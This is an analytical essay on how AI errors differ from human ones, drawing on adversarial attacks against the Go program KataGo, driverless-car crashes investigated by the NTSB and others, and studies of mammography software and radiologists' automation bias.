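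A human can also use the method without a program's help during play. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server at the time, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

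KataGo's error was easy to recognize but hard to foresee. Any reasonably experienced player watching the game would see that the ring was in danger. But although Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, nobody had exploited the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Rings of this kind are very uncommon in normal play.

### Attempted repairs

If a novice can learn to protect a ring in a few minutes, it seems a superhuman program should be able to learn it too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching programs to do this. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are so strong, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and playing the game already means resisting an opponent.

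Wu made the first repair. From December 2022, he had KataGo start a small fraction of its practice games, at first about 0.08%, from positions with rings in them. The adversary that had found the weakness then won none of 400 games against an updated KataGo that searched before each move. But when researchers trained the adversary further against the updated program, the adversary began to win again with a slightly different ring.

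Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, but the final adversary still beat the final KataGo in many games. The training also weakened KataGo, since the unrepaired 2022 version won 66% of its games against the version that had been through all nine rounds.

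In their third attempt, the researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Wu had suspected that KataGo struggled to judge large rings because its network works from small patches of the board. The new program played at the level of top human players but had the same weakness.

The table shows how often adversaries beat each version. The researchers had trained each adversary specifically against the version it faced.

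| Go program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practised on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practised on rings | 4,096 | 75% |
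| KataGo, May 2024, practised on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries changed as well as KataGo, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. The repairs made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. The researchers used more than four times as much computing power on the adversary for the transformer program as on the program itself. Against the repaired versions of KataGo, they needed at most about a quarter as much computing power as the program had taken.

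Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings. Human players see little difference between rings and find them all about equally easy to handle, but practice on some rings did not reliably help the programs with others. Tseng and colleagues also found one attack without a ring. In that attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then kept it from recovering.

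They call a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would reliably and intentionally do much better. None of the Go programs met this standard, because an amateur could have defended against the attacks virtually every time. A program can therefore play far better than any person on average and still play worse than an amateur in positions that an opponent can bring about at will.

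Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network with convolutional and transformer parts that lowered a measure of the ring attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But that test used the known attack, and earlier repairs had also done well against known attacks before a newly trained adversary defeated them. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of programs like it.

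### Accidents, where nobody is searching

In all these cases somebody searched hard for the failure, so the win rates and error rates above are not estimates of how often a system will fail when nobody is trying to make it fail. A dirty camera lens adds noise to a picture, but the noise does not line up with a network's weights. In the worked example, alignment with the weights accounts for the whole difference between 5.9 and 0.015. Likewise, an ordinary opponent has no reason to spend 100 moves building a ring around a KataGo group that surrounds a few hopeless stones.

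However, rare failures can matter a lot when a system is widely used. Suppose a system fails on one ordinary input in a million. A test on 1,000 inputs could estimate its average performance accurately but would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the failure. If the system handled ten million inputs a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

Some similar failures also occur without an attacker. Beginners at Go learn early about the ladder, a chase across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at a time. Many Go programs misjudge ladders, even when they search thousands of positions per move. They have also occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured, in positions an intermediate player would judge correctly. Wu fixed both problems in KataGo by using separate, hand-written code to give its network the relevant facts, which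 was possible only because people already knew about the problems.

In a more recent example from software, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, gave AI agents different versions of programs to check for security flaws. Programmers had written these versions in the normal course of their work. The agents' results differed greatly between versions that did the same job and contained the same flaw. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, so the finding is better evidence that the agents are brittle than that their errors are alien.

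Attacks and accidents can also be hard to tell apart, because anyone who gains from a system's errors has a reason to try different inputs until one works, and may never think of this as an attack. After the ring strategy became public, online Go players found new versions of it. People who deal regularly with an automated system for loans or insurance claims could find its weaknesses in the same way.

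Deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail is most useful for finding out what it has not learned. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared image networks to a "Potemkin village" that is convincing on ordinary data but exposed as a fake on inputs that rarely occur. That may be too harsh, given the evidence that the networks use real patterns. But KataGo's record against professionals did not reveal that it misjudged rings, and neither did its confidence during the games. A person could have caught the error by looking at the ring, but only if they were still checking the moves of a program that had been right about almost everything else.

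People can also be led into errors on purpose, like the children who answer "yolk". Their mistake is easy to cause, but anyone who hears the questions understands why it happened and can guess who else will make it. It took a specially trained program to find the moves that lead KataGo into its mistake.

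## Driverless cars and human drivers

Researchers had to search for the moves that beat KataGo, but driverless cars run into difficult situations by chance, on roads they share with human drivers. Their crashes leave official records, and for two of the failures below, investigators also worked out what an attentive human driver would have done.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB,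 2019).

The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software predicted an object's path by classifying the object and combining the usual goal of that class with the object's past movements. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past movements. It gave objects of the class "other" no goal and treated them as standing still.

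| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
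| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before the impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber's design allowed. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. No alarm sounded during that second. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the system could no longer prevent the collision, and the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

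The software also had no provision for people crossing a road away from a marked crossing. It could have predicted her path from her measured speed only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid hitting her. Street lights lit her path and nothing blocked the view. Four days later, at about the same time of night, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the spot could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. A driver might well have been unsure at first whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a pedestrian, but would still have seen it moving across the road. This was an alien error, because it is hard to imagine a competent person forgetting which way something was moving each time they changed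 their mind about what it was.

The operator's failure was ordinary. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, which is related to automation bias and makes people stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

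Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross the road outside marked crossings. Its operators routinely encountered them, its training course used motorised dummies to simulate them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But an operator who had watched the car handle ordinary traffic had little reason to suspect that it could lose track of a person's movement in this way.

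The Volvo's own, simpler emergency braking system might have prevented the death, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past movements when it reclassified the object, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

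### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to a Cruise car's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.8 seconds later with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it drove off again and dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

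The engineering firm Exponent explained the second movement in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later released with parts blacked out. The software had the woman's position wrong and classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not treat this as a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them. The car eventually stopped because her body was holding back one of its wheels and the software responded to the mismatch in wheel speeds.

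A human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Exponent estimated that a reasonable driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a person landing in the lane, and then more than a second to brake. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the car's behaviour in the seconds before that. While the woman was walking across the Cruise car's own lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. The software then tracked her as she stood in the next lane with the Nissan approaching, but did not account for a possible collision between them. Koopman notes that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing this. Exponent agrees but adds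 that others would not have reacted. Human drivers evidently vary in this situation, so the car's behaviour up to the impact falls within the human range, though not at the better end of it.

There is no such disagreement about what happened next. Exponent judged that an alert driver would have known that they had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". The car instead pulled over, as a driver sensibly might after scraping a door. Like the Welsh bus driver who took a double-decker under a low bridge, it followed a routine that suited a different situation. But to make the car's mistake, a human driver would have had to overlook a person who had just gone under the wheels, while the bus driver overlooked only the height of his vehicle.

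People recognised the error almost at once. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, and one of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. But the car had acted a twentieth of a second after its mistake and was already pulling over, so their recognition was of little use as a safeguard. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again.

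Cruise also showed poor foresight. When investigators asked its employees about tracking a pedestrian through an impact like this one, some called the situation unrealistic or an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but a car that drives in a city for long enough will encounter many unusual sequences, and the rule of stopping when someone may be under the car covers many of them.

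### School buses, 2025 and 2026

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on the driver's side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, went around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reviewed footage from its bus cameras and found 19 similar cases.

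Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is a formal notice of a defect that can be repaired without taking the car to a garage. By late January 2026, Waymo's cars had improperly passed school buses in Austin at least two dozen times, including at least four times after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

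*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary account, describes one of these later cases, which is unusually well documented. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on an undivided road in Austin. The car's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

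An attentive driver would have stopped and stayed stopped, as Texas law requires. But five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Of the three failures, this one looks the most human, because people made the same mistake at the same place and the immediate cause was a human assistant's wrong answer. A human driver who had stopped correctly in clear daylight, though, would not then have asked someone in another state whether the vehicle ahead was a bus.

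Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in Austin. That may be true, but it depends on how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus there, which he did not say. Waymo's cars committed two dozen violations in the first five months of school. At that rate, they would commit about 50 in a school year, or one for every 200 by human drivers. They would therefore have the better record only if they made up more than about one in 200 of all encounters with stopped buses.

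In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the new software. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Opening an inquiry does not establish that the recall failed, and the months after the update far outnumber the months of school before it, so most incidents could fall in that period even if the rate had dropped. But the later incidents do show that the update did not eliminate the problem.

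### One fault in every car

One taxi driver's misjudgment of a collision is little evidence of how another driver would behave, but cars that run the same software share its faults. The clearest documented case is Cruise's recall after the San Francisco crash exposed a fault in a single component, the "Collision Detection Subsystem". According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2023), the fault could make a car try to pull over after a crash when it should stay put. The notice lists 950 potentially affected units, any of which could have responded the same way.

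Human errors also cluster, for example at badly placed railway signals, but train drivers approaching the same signal differ in alertness and experience, and most of them stop. Identical cars are less likely to vary in this way. But a company can correct all its cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Cruise sent its repair to its supervised test cars over the air. The Waymo case shows that this ability helps only if the correction is good.

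Repetition also makes an error easier to foresee. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that, after nine violations in Atlanta, the school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo car near a stop. The drivers could anticipate that the software might fail without knowing why. Nobody could have given a similar warning to the driver of the first bus or to the woman in San Francisco.

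### Crash rates

Three failures don't show how often driverless cars crash. Waymo employees wrote the most detailed comparison by type of crash, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025). It compares Waymo's cars, driving with nobody at the wheel, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse.

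Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used claims records from the insurer Swiss Re as a partial check. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Insurance claims don't depend on how police or a car company count crashes, but this study wasn't independent either, because its co-authors included Waymo employees.

The choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. They are much less informative about deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatality per 80 million miles, so we would expect even average drivers to have fewer than one over 56.7 million miles.

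In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), academics at the University of Central Florida, compared accidents that happened in similar circumstances. They drew on records of 2,100 accidents involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems and 35,113 involving human drivers. Automated vehicles did better in most conditions but worse at dawn and dusk (odds ratio 5.25) and when turning (odds ratio 1.98).

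Those two figures come from comparing accidents with other accidents, not with miles driven. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 100 crashes, 4 of them at dusk, and automated cars have 20, also 4 of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 4 to 96 for people and 4 to 16 for automated cars, which gives an odds ratio of 6 even though both crash at dusk equally often. A high ratio could also mean that companies did more of their driving at dusk. The study therefore supports the claim that automated vehicles crash in a different mix of situations better than the claim that they are five times as dangerous at dusk. It also predates most of the driverless miles behind Waymo's figures, and some of the vehicles it covers only assisted a human driver.

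Uber's test cars also had an unusual mix of crashes. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind. Drivers following the test cars may have misjudged when the cars would slow down, but this is only a possibility without a comparable count for human-driven cars on the same routes.

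These statistics also compare the car with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or watching television, whereas the crash investigators compared it with an attentive driver. A driverless car can have a much lower crash rate than the average driver simply because it can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, and still do worse than an attentive driver in situations its designers did not plan for.

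A driverless car may sometimes do better than an attentive driver too. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a stopped vehicle near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and its model estimated that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model starts with the car already going 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a school when children were arriving. NHTSA's investigation covers that question.

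A system can therefore crash less often than people and still fail in ways that people would not. Cruise described the October 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and that record did not reveal the fault in its collision software. Suppose that human drivers injure 100 people over some distance and driverless cars injure 20, including 5 whom an ordinary driver would not have hit. The driverless cars are much safer overall, but eyesight tests, breath tests and speed cameras, which societies introduced because they know how people drive badly, would not have prevented those 5 injuries.

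## Reading medical scans

Radiology allows a direct comparison of human and machine errors, because doctors and software read the same medical scans and a biopsy or later illness often shows who was right. Radiologists also have a way to catch errors without predicting where they will occur. In Swedish breast screening, for example, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and either may catch what the other missed. If software replaces one of them, the value of this check depends on how often the software and the remaining radiologist miss the same cancers.

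### Detectors that recognised the hospital

Some of the best-known alien errors in medical AI come from shortcuts, misleading cues that image networks can pick up from their training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays, drawing on 158,323 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

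The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Recognising the hospital could account for much of the 0.931 score. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the lungs at all, was therefore enough to score 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the X-rays from both. One cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but most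 parts of an image were enough alone to identify the hospital.

Identifying the hospital doesn't help a network rank X-rays that all come from the same one. When tested on each training hospital separately, the pneumonia network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either, so the test on both training hospitals combined had overstated how well it detected pneumonia.

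The researchers also tested the cause by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The fall in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the rise on the training hospitals is clear and came with no improvement in Indiana.

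Shortcuts were even easier for networks to learn in COVID-19 detection. In 2020 several research groups took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt detectors of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and more than 112,000 older X-rays from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

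To find out why, the researchers first mapped which pixels influenced the networks most. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image. Next, they trained another network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 cases. It altered the lungs, where the disease leaves signs, but it frequently added or removed the markers too. Finally, they swapped the markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a healthy one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the sick one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

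Testing at a new hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut, because some of them work there too. Zech and colleagues mention that a network meant to detect collapsed lungs may instead learn to detect the chest tubes doctors use to treat them. It could then score well at any hospital and still miss new patients in an emergency department, who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a metal token, so errors caused by this shortcut are alien. They are also hard to notice at the hospital that supplied the training data, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer there. Zech and his colleagues' network could tell two departments' X-rays apart without a single error, but the researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that one department's scanners stored them with inverted colours.

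### Evaluations since then

These detectors are from 2018 and 2020, and researchers have since learned to look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to find them. In COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, the networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the COVID-19 X-rays and the others. They detected no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful data collection seems to remove at least some of these shortcuts.

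Accuracy can still fall when the scans come from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of X-rays from one institution. It scored 0.76 on the set it had partly trained on and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year later into the pandemic.

More recent evaluations focus on commercial software for breast screening. They mostly count errors, so they can show that a system works well or badly for certain patients but can't rule out shortcuts. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a large comparison in which the software was about as reliable as radiologists when it cleared a scan, but raised more false alarms among patients it rated as intermediate risk. *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes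 50 Percent Higher Likelihood* (Diagnostic Imaging) describes another evaluation, in which false alarms were 50% more likely for Black women.

Software also missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers (14%) in research summarised by Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* (2025). Reviewers classed 95 of these as actionable. The software missed cancers more often in younger women and when tumours were two centimetres or less. People also find small tumours hard to see, so this pattern looks less alien than the reliance on metal tokens.

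Software can be right to recall a patient but wrong about where the cancer is, and counting correct recalls can miss this error. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes five breasts containing eight cancers. The software would have recalled all five patients, but it marked the wrong place for four of the cancers. Five breasts are too few for a general conclusion, but a surgeon needs to know where the cancer is, and a score for the whole breast doesn't show this.

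### Overlap between the misses

Radiologists make some well-known kinds of errors. After finding one abnormality, a radiologist may stop searching and miss a second, an error called satisfaction of search. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people also miss disease more often when it is rarer, and says that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer. Software doesn't get bored after hundreds of normal scans, so one might expect it to miss different cancers.

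The best evidence on this comes from South Korea, where Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied women who had already had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. They ran commercial software on the mammograms of 454 such women and compared its results with what radiologists had originally reported:

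| | Software found the cancer | Software missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found the cancer | 205 | 38 |
| Radiologist missed it | 66 | 145 |

The software and the radiologists missed 145 of the same cancers. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have shared about 85. They disagreed about 104 other cancers, and their overall agreement gives a κ of about 0.54.

This is weaker evidence of human-like vision than it may appear. Doctors used other means, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, to find the cancers that radiologists had missed on the mammogram. Some of these cancers may have been invisible on a mammogram, and any reader, human or software, would miss those. Most of the women also had dense breast tissue, which hides tumours. The study had no second radiologist to compare with the first, so it can't show whether a colleague would have shared more or fewer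 of the first radiologist's misses than the software did.

The software in the lesion study also tended to fail where people did. It didn't correctly locate 13 cancers, and the median human error rate on those 13 was 62.6%.

Cases where only the radiologist or only the software fails are more useful for seeing how their errors differ. In the Korean study, 68% of the women whose cancer only the radiologist found had previously had breast-conserving surgery, compared with 41% of those whose cancer only the software found. Jung and colleagues suggest that radiologists are better at recognising the distortions that surgery leaves.

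van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, asked 14 radiologists to examine 26 cancers on which software and earlier human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the software missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those that people missed. So people had overlooked some fairly large tumours. But the researchers counted a cancer as missed by people if even one earlier reader had missed it, and other readers may have found it easily. The sample is also too small to say much about other differences, such as whether people miss more calcium deposits.

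False alarms seem to overlap less than misses. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a study of three-dimensional mammograms in which software and radiologists each raised false alarms on 10% of exams, but only 13% of the false alarms were raised by both. *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that false alarms raised only by the software were most often harmless calcium deposits, while those raised only by radiologists were most often masses.

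Some of the software's apparent false alarms may turn out to be early warnings of cancer, so whether a flag counts as an error depends on how long researchers follow the patient. Of the 271 cancers the software found in the Korean study, it had also marked 81 on earlier mammograms, a median of 13.3 months before diagnosis. Among women with dense breasts whom radiologists had cleared, those flagged by software were more likely to develop cancer within five years, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

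### The value of unlike errors

Suppose two readers each miss a share *p* of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss *p*² of them. For equally accurate readers, κ can again be read as the share of results that the second copies from the first. On the copied cases, both miss whenever the first does, so the total is κ*p* + (1 − κ)*p*², which is the same as:

share missed by both = *p*² + κ*p*(1 − *p*)

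If each reader misses 20%, the share missed by both is 4% when κ is 0, 12% when κ is 0.5 and 20% when κ is 1. In the last case, the second reader catches nothing the first missed. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate second readers should therefore prefer the one whose errors are less like the first reader's.

There is evidence that software and radiologists make different errors. One study tested software on mammograms that radiologists had read as negative, all from women who developed cancer before their next screening. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the software correctly located 73 of the 224 cancers, or 32.6%.

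Two readers who make different mistakes catch more cancers together, but only up to a point. If 10% of cancers don't show up on a mammogram, any pair of readers will miss at least that 10%. Such pairs also raise more false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, between them they flag 19% when κ is 0 but only 14.5% when κ is 0.5. Somebody also has to settle the readers' disagreements.

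A person who has to settle disagreements between software and radiologists may not do it well. In a trial with nearly 55,000 women, software and radiologists each sent suspicious mammograms to a panel of radiologists, who decided whom to recall. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that panel members were up to three times as likely to trust a human's opinion as the software's, even though the software had been shown to find more cancers. Using software as a second reader can't reduce missed cancers if people dismiss its correct warnings.

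### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist (as for most women) or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

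Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the software group, with 44% less reading work. Cutting two readings per woman by 44% leaves about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten women in that group must have had their scans read by only one radiologist.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

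| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio between the two interval-cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that screening with software was no more than 20% worse, and they did, but they did not show that it was better. The university's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" therefore overstates the result.

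From the figures above, screening found about 76 more cancers with software than without (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some would have appeared later, and finding those early may help the patient, but others might never have caused harm. The trial's follow-up is too short to distinguish between them.

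One radiologist with software thus did at least about as well as two radiologists. This may be because the software and the radiologist make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's, or because the software is more accurate than the second radiologist. The trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Radiologists who follow the software

The calculation of joint misses assumes a fixed κ, but κ can rise when one reader sees the other's answer. Suppose a radiologist and the software each miss 20% of cancers, at first independently. If the radiologist then adopts the software's answer on half of the scans, κ rises from 0 to 0.5 and the share of cancers missed by both triples from 4% to 12%, even though each still misses 20%. Differences between their errors protect patients only while the human reader judges independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept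 a machine's output against one's own judgement or other evidence, undermines that independence.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly wrong suggestions affect radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

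| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but even they got most of the ratings wrong. These figures overstate the likely harm, because a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer. It may only change how soon a patient comes back.

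*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined how well readers catch cancers that software has missed. Ten readers from Britain's national breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these when working alone and 39% with the software's output on the screen. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these scans when readers had the software, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

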